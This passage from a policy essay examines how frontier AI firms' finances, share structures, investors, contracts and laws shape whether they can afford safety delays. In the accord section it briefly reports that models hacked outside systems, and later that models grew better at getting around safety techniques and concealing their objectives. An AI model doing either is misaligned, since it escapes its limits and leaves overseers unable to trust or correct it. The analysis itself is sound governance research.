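Safety work that also helps the firm commercially, such as training models to follow instructions and protecting their weights, would probably survive budget cuts. Research on dangers that only future models will pose is easier to drop, because it earns nothing now and rivals share the benefit when the firm publishes it. Tests for harm to people who are not customers are also vulnerable, because a firm has less financial reason to prevent harm it does not pay for. Workplace injuries were similarly more common where employers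 paid less for them.

Outsiders might not notice such cuts for a long time. Cohn and Wardlaw found that even industrial companies generally don't track what they spend on safety.

### Compute contracts as a form of debt

Anthropic has little ordinary debt, but its compute contracts have some of the same effects because the payments continue when revenue falls. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million a quarter and spends $70 million on contracted compute and $25 million on everything else. If revenue falls by 10 percent, the firm is $5 million short and has to cut everything else by a fifth. If it had rented half of the compute by the month, it could have spread the cut over $60 million of spending, a reduction of about 8 percent. Long contracts therefore concentrate cuts on spending the firm has not committed to, including most of its safety work.

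The firm might have done nothing wrong to cause the shortfall. A rival's price cut would be enough, as in Bolton and Scharfstein's theory.

Unlike a debt, a compute contract gives the firm something it can use. A firm that has lost customers must still pay for its idle chips, and its safety researchers could use them at almost no extra cost. A fall in demand could increase the compute available for safety even as the budget for staff shrinks. But the researchers would have to compete for them with colleagues who want to train a better model and win the customers back. The firm could also rent the chips to a competitor, as SpaceX does.

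The effect on safety work therefore depends on why the firm is short of money. If customers have left, the firm has spare compute that the safety team can use. If customers are still waiting but investors refuse to fund further growth, the safety team is using chips that the firm could otherwise use to serve those customers.

### Mergers and rescues

A firm that cannot cut enough to cover its shortfall may have to find a buyer. OpenAI is the most likely to need one, given its trouble raising money. The buyer would want its models, customers and chips, but might see a second safety team as an easy way to save money.

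A merger that cuts safety staff could still increase the safety work done on each model. Suppose two firms each have 100 safety researchers and one line of frontier models. After they merge, the new company drops one line and keeps 130 of the researchers. The merger has eliminated 35 percent of the safety jobs, but the remaining line has 30 percent more researchers than before. If the company instead keeps both lines and divides the researchers evenly, each line gets only 65.

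Many researchers might leave before any deal. Brown and Matsa found in *Boarding a Sinking Ship?* (2016) that people are less willing to apply for jobs at firms in financial distress. Good safety researchers can easily find work elsewhere, and some joined because of their employer's safety promises, which a new owner might not keep. Even if a rival hired them, the distressed firm's own models would still need testing.

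A rescue by a supplier carries a further risk, because a cloud company that is owed billions would want the firm to sell as much as possible, as lenders do when they gain control of an industrial company. A buyer with large profits and a good reputation might be more careful, since it has more to lose from an accident than a nearly bankrupt firm does. In the gambling example, a buyer that paid off the $100 million debt would choose to test the model.

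### Why less money could also mean less danger

Most of these studies look at one firm's finances while business conditions in its industry stay the same. When a whole industry booms, accidents can become more common even though firms have more money for safety. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices they cannot control. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially, because the output lost to each hour of precautions was now worth more. When a mine's owner received extra cash but the price of the mine's metal did not change, injuries fell.

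Both effects could occur in AI. Extra money makes testing easier to afford, but the expectation of a huge market means that firms expect to lose more sales with each week of testing. If investors lost faith in AI altogether, firms would have less money but also less to gain from hurrying. In the mines, the incentive to hurry was generally the stronger effect. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* offers some further support, finding more recalls of cars from American plants that run closer to full capacity. Deaths from coupling railway cars also fell sharply in the depression of the 1890s.

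A shortage of money could also make AI safer by slowing the development of the most dangerous models. Researchers would have more time to learn how to control them, even with smaller budgets. This doesn't apply to mines, where the danger per tonne of metal depends on the equipment.

Gan's formula for the monthly hazard can show how large a safety cut this extra time would offset. Suppose a funding shortage makes every firm progress half as fast, so that the race takes 36 months instead of 18. Under Gan's assumptions, a firm that loses half of its safety compute learns about 82 percent as fast as before, and one that loses three-quarters learns two-thirds as fast. The table gives the total hazard over the race, with the original 18-month race set at 100. For simplicity, it assumes that using a model is equally dangerous throughout.

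| | All danger comes from training new models | Half the danger comes from using existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 100 | 100 |
| Half the pace, same safety compute | 61 | 91 |
| Half the pace, half the safety compute | 72 | 107 |
| Half the pace, a quarter of the safety compute | 83 | 125 |

If the danger comes mainly from training new models, a shortage of money makes the race safer even when firms cut three-quarters of their safety compute. If half the danger comes from the use of existing models, for example by criminals for cyberattacks, the race becomes safer only if firms protect most of their safety work. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that safety research has steeply diminishing returns. If halving safety compute halved the speed of learning, firms in a slower race would know no more about safety at any given stage.

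A shortage of money is also unlikely to slow all firms equally, since Google and Meta have profits from other businesses and could cheaply rent the chips that a failing rival gave up. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend more on investors, had the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. If both dropped out, the average score would fall from 1.78 for the five American firms discussed earlier to 1.33 for the remaining three. Anthropic has enough cash for several years, so a shortage in 2027 would probably hit OpenAI first and leave fewer firms in the race, most of them with lower safety scores than OpenAI.

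## Who inside and outside the firm can insist on a delay

A firm with plenty of cash will still release its model on schedule unless someone who wants a delay has the authority to impose one. That authority comes from control rights, the power to elect directors and to approve or block decisions. Investors can have a large claim on a firm's profits without these rights. Amazon and Google have large sums at stake in Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), but they hold mainly non-voting shares. Dario Amodei reportedly owned only about 2 percent of the company before it listed (The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*), yet he and the other founders can together outvote all other shareholders on most questions.

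We therefore can't tell who could make a firm delay a release just from knowing that its investors are patient about profit. A good test is whether the delay would last after the firm missed a revenue target, even if employees who own shares wanted the release.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows directors to accept a costly delay but rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue over how directors strike this balance, but courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. Members of the public cannot enforce the duty.

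Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that five classes of shares divide most of the power.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
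| F | The seven founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share decides shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes split the same way as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders who wanted faster releases could replace only a few directors each year.

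The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its prospectus. Trustees may have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The four trustees then in office were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. At first the trust could elect only one of the company's five directors, but it could elect more as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Investors who bought shares in those years therefore knew that the trust would eventually choose most of the board.

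The trustees' independence is harder to judge. The founders helped select the first trustees, which the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee, but the move shows that a trustee with no shares can still go on to work for the company.

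Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article from before the filing, says the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reads the prospectus as giving the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right, because the trust works mainly through the directors it elects. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

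An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust under terms that outsiders could not read. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The main threat to the trust's authority may therefore come from inside the company rather than investors.

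Outside shareholders would struggle to defend the trust. Sharma explains that to enforce the agreement in court, they must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Apparently none of Anthropic's venture investors owned 5 percent of the company before it listed, so several large shareholders would have to act together. Someone who bought shares at the listing could not qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders' jointly owned company can also enforce the agreement, but if all of them chose to ignore it, smaller shareholders could not enforce it against them.

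### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Amodei and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan for a model can go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report too, but only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the dangers other developers already create. A firm is most likely to use that argument when a rival has just released something dangerous, so the extra approval applies when the pressure to hurry is strong. Sharma asks who would make sure management obtained this approval, and how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

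In other cases, it is unclear when a decision must go to the board. Frazier has seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on a dangerous release. Two directors, the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, make up a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety but apparently cannot stop a release by itself.

The full board could order a delay or dismiss Amodei. With every seat filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. But in early October 2026 one of those four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. Amodei would therefore have decided an evenly split vote on a release, unless he had a conflict of interest.

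Anthropic's structure therefore gives much more protection to a delay Amodei wants than to one he opposes. He himself announced the six-week training delay in November. Public shareholders who disliked it could sell their shares but could not remove him. Critics quoted in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) still expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

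Some of Anthropic's backers can put pressure on it without voting. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, although Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract. If a delay made Anthropic miss them, it could lose funding just as its sales fell short. Losing the full $30 billion would be painful but bearable, since it equals about 14 percent of the cash Anthropic had after its listing. A contract with Broadcom could help during a delay, because Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent, at 9 percent interest in normal conditions.

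The founders would also lose money if a delay hurt the share price. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10 percent fall would cost each founder $2 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so most of that loss would fall on their charities.

Employees are harder to predict. Anthropic grew from a small group of safety-minded researchers to more than 5,000 people, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who think it has at times struggled to keep its original culture. Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a rival, but those shares have no economic value, so the rule would hardly stop anyone from leaving. If the founders and most employees opposed a delay that the trust's directors insisted on, they could try to overrule the trust. If the founders wanted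 the delay, unhappy employees could leave but could not reverse it by voting.

### OpenAI's board before and after November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had reportedly committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

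OpenAI's board had the formal authority to impose any delay it liked, but that authority failed within days when the board used it to dismiss the chief executive over a different issue. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned.

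Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale may not have been the employees' main reason for supporting him, since they may also have trusted him more than the board, which had explained very little. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

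Microsoft was willing to wait years for a profit, but it intervened within three days when OpenAI's leadership changed. It did not need a vote because it could hire OpenAI's staff and supply the computing power they needed, which would have left the board with little to control.

Still, the crisis did not directly test a safety delay. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the two issues may have overlapped. Employees might also have accepted a three-month delay for a clearly explained danger more readily than the unexplained loss of their chief executive.

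Investors then attached conditions to new funding to change OpenAI's structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if the company did not convert to a more conventional form within two years. SoftBank set a tighter deadline as a condition of the 2025 round, and missing it could have cost OpenAI $20 billion. These investors were willing to fund large losses, but they wanted the cap on their profits removed.

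Investors got only part of the restructuring OpenAI had first proposed. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors.

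The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an unusually clear power to insist on a delay. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough.

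Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

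The foundation itself would lose heavily if a delay frightened investors. If it still holds 26 percent, its stake is worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in December. A 5 percent fall in that valuation would cost the foundation about $16 billion that it could have given to charity.

OpenAI has a clearer written power to stop a release than Anthropic, but it is less able to bear the consequences of using it. If a delay made OpenAI miss its revenue forecast, investors could not vote to release the model, but they could withhold further funding until it was on sale. Employees who expected to sell shares at a high price could again threaten to leave. The committee could probably maintain a short delay if it had strong evidence, but a long one would require the cooperation of investors and employees, whom it does not control.

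### Founder control, a parent company and a firm without products

Elon Musk can choose most of SpaceX's directors, so he could keep a delay in place even if the company repeatedly missed its targets, and nobody there could easily impose a delay he opposed. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. Mark Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta because he holds about three-fifths of the votes. At both companies, a delay depends almost entirely on the founder's judgment, whatever other shareholders think about losses.

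Google DeepMind has less independence than its founders wanted. They sold their company to Google in 2014 on terms that reportedly included an ethics board, then spent years negotiating for more legal autonomy. The talks failed in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. If DeepMind's managers wanted a delay that Google's chief executive opposed, they would have to persuade Alphabet's board or Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of the shareholder votes.

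If Google chose to delay a model, the missed revenue would matter little. Alphabet had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so a delay that cost $4 billion would reduce a year's revenue by 1 percent. The value of employees' shares also depends heavily on advertising revenue, so they would have less reason than employees of OpenAI or Anthropic to rebel over one late model.

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, tried a different solution after he left OpenAI. In June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. The founders said this would leave its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". A firm with no sales cannot miss a revenue target or lose customers to a rival. Investors still valued Safe Superintelligence at a reported $32 billion by April 2025.

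Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so it depends completely on its investors, who can judge it only by its research. If a rival seemed about to reach superintelligence first, they would have little reason to pay for more caution. Staff could also leave. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025 and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. The company has published little about its voting rights, so outsiders cannot tell who could insist on a delay if Ilya Sutskever did not want one.

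### Investors with shares in several rivals

Investors with shares in several rivals might favour slowing down, because they care less about which one wins. In the earlier winner-take-all example, the leader is worth $2.6 trillion and the runner-up $100 billion. An investor with 1 percent of both firms has $27 billion whichever firm wins, while an investor with 1 percent of only one has either $26 billion or $1 billion.

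Suppose a delay would lower one firm's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but would also reduce by one point the chance of a catastrophe that would make both firms worthless. The investor with shares in only that firm would lose about $2.5 billion from its lower chance of winning and gain about $0.1 billion from the lower risk of catastrophe. The investor with shares in both would lose nothing from the change in odds and gain about $0.27 billion, and so should support the delay.

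The same investor, who owns both firms and so has no reason to care which one wins, might still oppose a slowdown by both because it would delay their profits. If everyone's profits arrived three months later and the investor wanted a return of 12 percent a year, the delay would cost about $0.75 billion. To be worth that, the slowdown would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by nearly three percentage points.

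Economists disagree about whether investors who own shares in competing firms soften competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that American air fares were 3 to 7 percent higher because the same investment funds owned shares in competing airlines. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) found that this link came from the market shares used in the measure of common ownership, not from who owned the airlines. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with each firm maximising its own profit than with common ownership softening competition.

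Investors might influence the decision to delay without giving any orders. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz found in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023) that managers' pay depended less on their own firm's performance when its large shareholders also owned shares in its competitors. Under a similar pay scheme at an AI firm, managers who approved a delay would lose less pay. But the founders of Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta already own billions of dollars of shares, so changes to their annual pay would hardly matter to them.

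Shareholders with stakes in several AI firms also have few votes, and the founders or the foundation can outvote them at every large frontier firm. They would have more influence when a firm needed new money, as OpenAI did in December 2026. There is no public record of investors using that influence to ask rival AI firms to slow down. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly discouraged such requests by asking investors not to back competitors such as Anthropic and xAI, but with limited success.

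Google develops its own models and owns part of Anthropic, so it has a direct interest in two competitors. If it owned a tenth of Anthropic, it would still lose $90 when a customer moved $100 of profit from Google's models to Claude, so it would keep trying to beat Anthropic. Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12 percent. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it has little reason to care which of the three comes first, but it would lose money if they all bought fewer chips.

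## Contract terms and laws that could make caution affordable

Even if a board has the authority to delay a release, the firm still has to fund the delay and may lose customers to rivals in the meantime. Contracts and laws could reduce either problem. Some proposals would only help a firm wait without running out of cash, and its rivals would gain as much from the delay as before. Others would reduce the advantage of releasing first, which would also affect a firm like Google that has plenty of money.

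### Money set aside for a delay

The 90-day test Sharma recommends is part of a larger plan in which the company would decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release. Managers who bypassed the rules would have to answer to a board committee and face consequences set beforehand.

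Sharma wants boards to ensure that there is money for a pause. A stricter version would put the money in an account and let only a board committee release it. OpenAI would need about $25 billion to cover a delay that left it three months behind throughout 2027. If its investors want 20 percent a year and the money earns 4 percent in the bank, the reserve would cost them about $4 billion a year in forgone returns. Anthropic already has far more cash than a 90-day delay would use, so the rules on authority would matter more to it than the account.

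A reserve is most likely to fail when the firm runs short of cash, because the board will then be tempted to spend it on wages or chips. The reserve also doesn't keep customers from leaving during the pause.

### Terms that investors and customers could accept

No frontier AI firm is known to have an agreement that protects its safety budget from investors or excuses a target it missed because of a safety delay. But investors already attach conditions to their money, and those conditions could protect safety work. Suppose an investor must provide $5 billion if a firm reaches a revenue target by June 30. The contract could move that deadline to August 29 if the firm takes a 60-day safety pause.

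Such a clause would address the problem Bolton and Scharfstein describe, in which investors stop funding a firm after a bad year because they can't tell what caused it. If an outside evaluator certified the pause, investors would know that bad management was not to blame. A rival would also have less to gain from cutting its prices during the pause. However, managers whose new model was late for other reasons would be tempted to call the delay a safety pause, so the evaluator would have to be independent. The clause would also protect only money already promised, so investors could still refuse to join the next funding round.

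Investors could also require a minimum share of compute for safety, much as lenders limit a company's total debt. OpenAI's vague promise of 20 percent shows that the contract would have to state what total the share is taken from and over what period. Even if every firm met the minimum, it would lose some of its effect, because firms in Gan's model speed up when the danger falls. In that model, doubling every firm's safety share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 68 percent. Real firms would probably speed up less, because Gan's firms, unlike real ones, lose nothing when they take compute away from customers.

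Customers have some power too. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI should negotiate for notice when a promised protection changes materially, and for the right to leave where feasible. A firm that weakened its tests to save time could then lose sales. This would work for protections that customers value, such as data privacy, but would do little for precautions against an epidemic.

### Publishing what firms spend and whom they harm

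If firms published their safety spending, investors, customers and job applicants could reward the more careful ones. The figures would be useful only if every firm used the same definitions, because the same firm can report 5 or 15 percent of its technical staff as working on safety, depending on what it counts. A fair report would list safety research, safeguards on customers' requests and the protection of model weights separately, with the compute used for each. Auditors would have to check the categories, since firms would gain from relabelling ordinary product work as safety.

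Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing the harm its products could do to everyone else. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that Anthropic describes its efforts rather than the results. In the new statement, Anthropic would disclose, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti and Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks that could help identify what is missing. It includes the case of a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged.

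A candid statement could cost the firm money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that plaintiffs may use the company's own public statements about AI risks against it in court. The firm's lawyers would therefore want the statement to be vague, unless the law prescribed its contents or gave some protection to firms that disclosed a danger early.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm pay for harm to people who are not its customers, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. He also thinks liability alone would not ensure safety.

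The following example shows why he may be right. A firm worth $200 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion. A safeguard costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance, which is worth $5 billion a year to the public. But the firm can lose no more than $200 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $1 billion a year to the firm's owners. They would pay for it only if the firm could lose at least $600 billion.

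Insurance could make the firm pay part of this cost before an accident happens. If insurers covered $50 billion of the damage, a fair premium would be $500 million a year without the safeguard and $250 million with it. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the firm. But the $250 million discount is much smaller than the cost of the safeguard. Nolan reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Insurers also lack a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

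AI firms could cover larger losses by sharing liability, as American nuclear reactor operators do. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators buy private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, up to a legal limit. A similar arrangement would give AI firms a reason to watch one another's safety, because each would help pay for a rival's accident. But the public would still bear losses above the limit, and victims would be paid only if they could show which model had harmed them.

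Making an AI firm liable for everyday errors may change little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds similar results in its model with and without liability for accidents, presumably because business customers already pay less for AI that causes them losses. In the paper's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises safety investment, but a strict minimum reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

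### Subsidies for safety research

A government could pay for safety research that brings a firm no sales, but the grant might replace money the firm would have spent anyway. If a firm that spends $100 million on safety receives a $50 million grant and cuts its own safety spending by $40 million, total safety spending rises by only $10 million. Governments could avoid much of this by funding universities and nonprofits instead, although these would need access to frontier models.

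Subsidised safety research that succeeds may also encourage firms to speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if firms kept the same pace. But firms respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the safety gain.

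### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, both in training and in use.
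- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups.

The fourth layer could help when executives ignore a warning. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, such warnings should also reach directors. But the committee will be only as independent as the board, and Elon Musk can choose most of SpaceX's directors.

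The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It does not require companies to publish their audits, and it does not limit how fast they develop new models. Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in it. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

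Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each firm still gains as much from speed as before. But the model can't show how well the audits will work, and audits might slow a firm down if they found faults it then had to fix.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh describes the principles in detail.

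The first three mainly concern information. Firms would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would also work inside each firm, as Amodei had proposed in September. The testing principle would also let the government block a release or stop a training run, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

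The fourth principle would limit how fast AI can improve itself by making a firm wait before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. If a firm finished a better model every ten weeks, a 60-day wait would keep its capability researchers on an older model for six-sevenths of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would never use the newest one.

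The wait would apply to every frontier firm, so none would fall behind by obeying it. It would also make a lead less valuable. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth thirty months of progress at the old pace, but only twelve months if the wait limited the speedup to four times.

If a law made firms wait before using a significantly improved model, they might avoid the wait by improving their models in steps too small to count as significant. Anthropic's voluntary version lets safety researchers use the new model immediately. A similar exception in the law would be hard to enforce because some safety work also makes models more capable. Evaluators inside the firm would have to see which experiments the model was helping with.

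The fifth principle would block firms from training or deploying a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Suppose one firm could finish its model in March and its safeguards in September, while a rival could finish its model in May and its safeguards in July. The first firm would release its model two months before its rival without the rule, but two months after it with the rule. Both firms would therefore compete to develop safeguards as well as capabilities.

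Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on compute because they reward firms for making models safer. As Parekh points out, they also don't directly reduce demand for chips, so suppliers that invest in AI firms have less reason to oppose them. But the thresholds depend on tests that work. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

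On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Unlike Amodei, they did not say who would enforce the limits.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competitors who want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, as an article in Lawfare explains. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to an agreement on a common security test. An agreement to release nothing before June would be much riskier, because cartels also withhold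 products.

The terms that make a pause easier to enforce may also make it harder to defend under antitrust law. Anthropic thinks a credible pause must say what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, and must let each firm verify that the others have stopped. As another Lawfare article points out, this would look like a detailed agreement between competitors about when to sell their products. Public safety is not a reliable defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because competition might lead to unsafe buildings.

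In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Such statements may not be enough, because courts generally require evidence of an agreement, not just similar behaviour. But successful plaintiffs can collect three times their damages. If ten million subscribers had each overpaid by $5 a month for six months, their losses would be $300 million and the companies would owe $900 million.

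Legal uncertainty also discourages more modest cooperation. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms about a shared security problem. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may keep firms from going further.

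AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants a narrower "safe harbor" for work on safety and cybersecurity, so that firms know in advance what they may do together. Others think existing law is flexible enough. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that firms already have several ways to cooperate on safety, which differ in protection and oversight. Gan notes that official guidance already applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards.

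If the government set the pace, firms could avoid most of the problem of making agreements with rivals, because each would be obeying a law instead. They could also slow down separately. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can wait for each other without a contract as long as each can see what the other is doing. Published reports from outside evaluators could help them see this.

### More slack or a smaller prize

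| Measure | Does it make a delay easier to afford? | Does it make moving first less valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved money | Yes | No |
| Relaxed investor targets | Yes, for money already promised | No |
| Published spending and risks | No | Slightly, if buyers prefer careful firms |
| Liability and insurance | No | Only where haste causes harm that victims can trace |
| Safety subsidies | Partly | No |
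| White House accord | No | No |
| Legal waiting period | Yes, because rivals wait too | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, if rivals also lack safeguards | Yes, for models without safeguards |
| Agreed slowdown | Yes, while rivals comply | Yes, while rivals comply |

Measures that only give firms more financial room to delay would help OpenAI most and change little at Google or SpaceX, whose owners can already pay for a delay. Measures that reduce the payoff from winning would affect all of these firms, but might also make investors less willing to finance losses, because a one-in-four chance of a huge win is worth less if the law makes the win smaller. A firm might then have less reason to hurry but also less money for safety.

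### Objections

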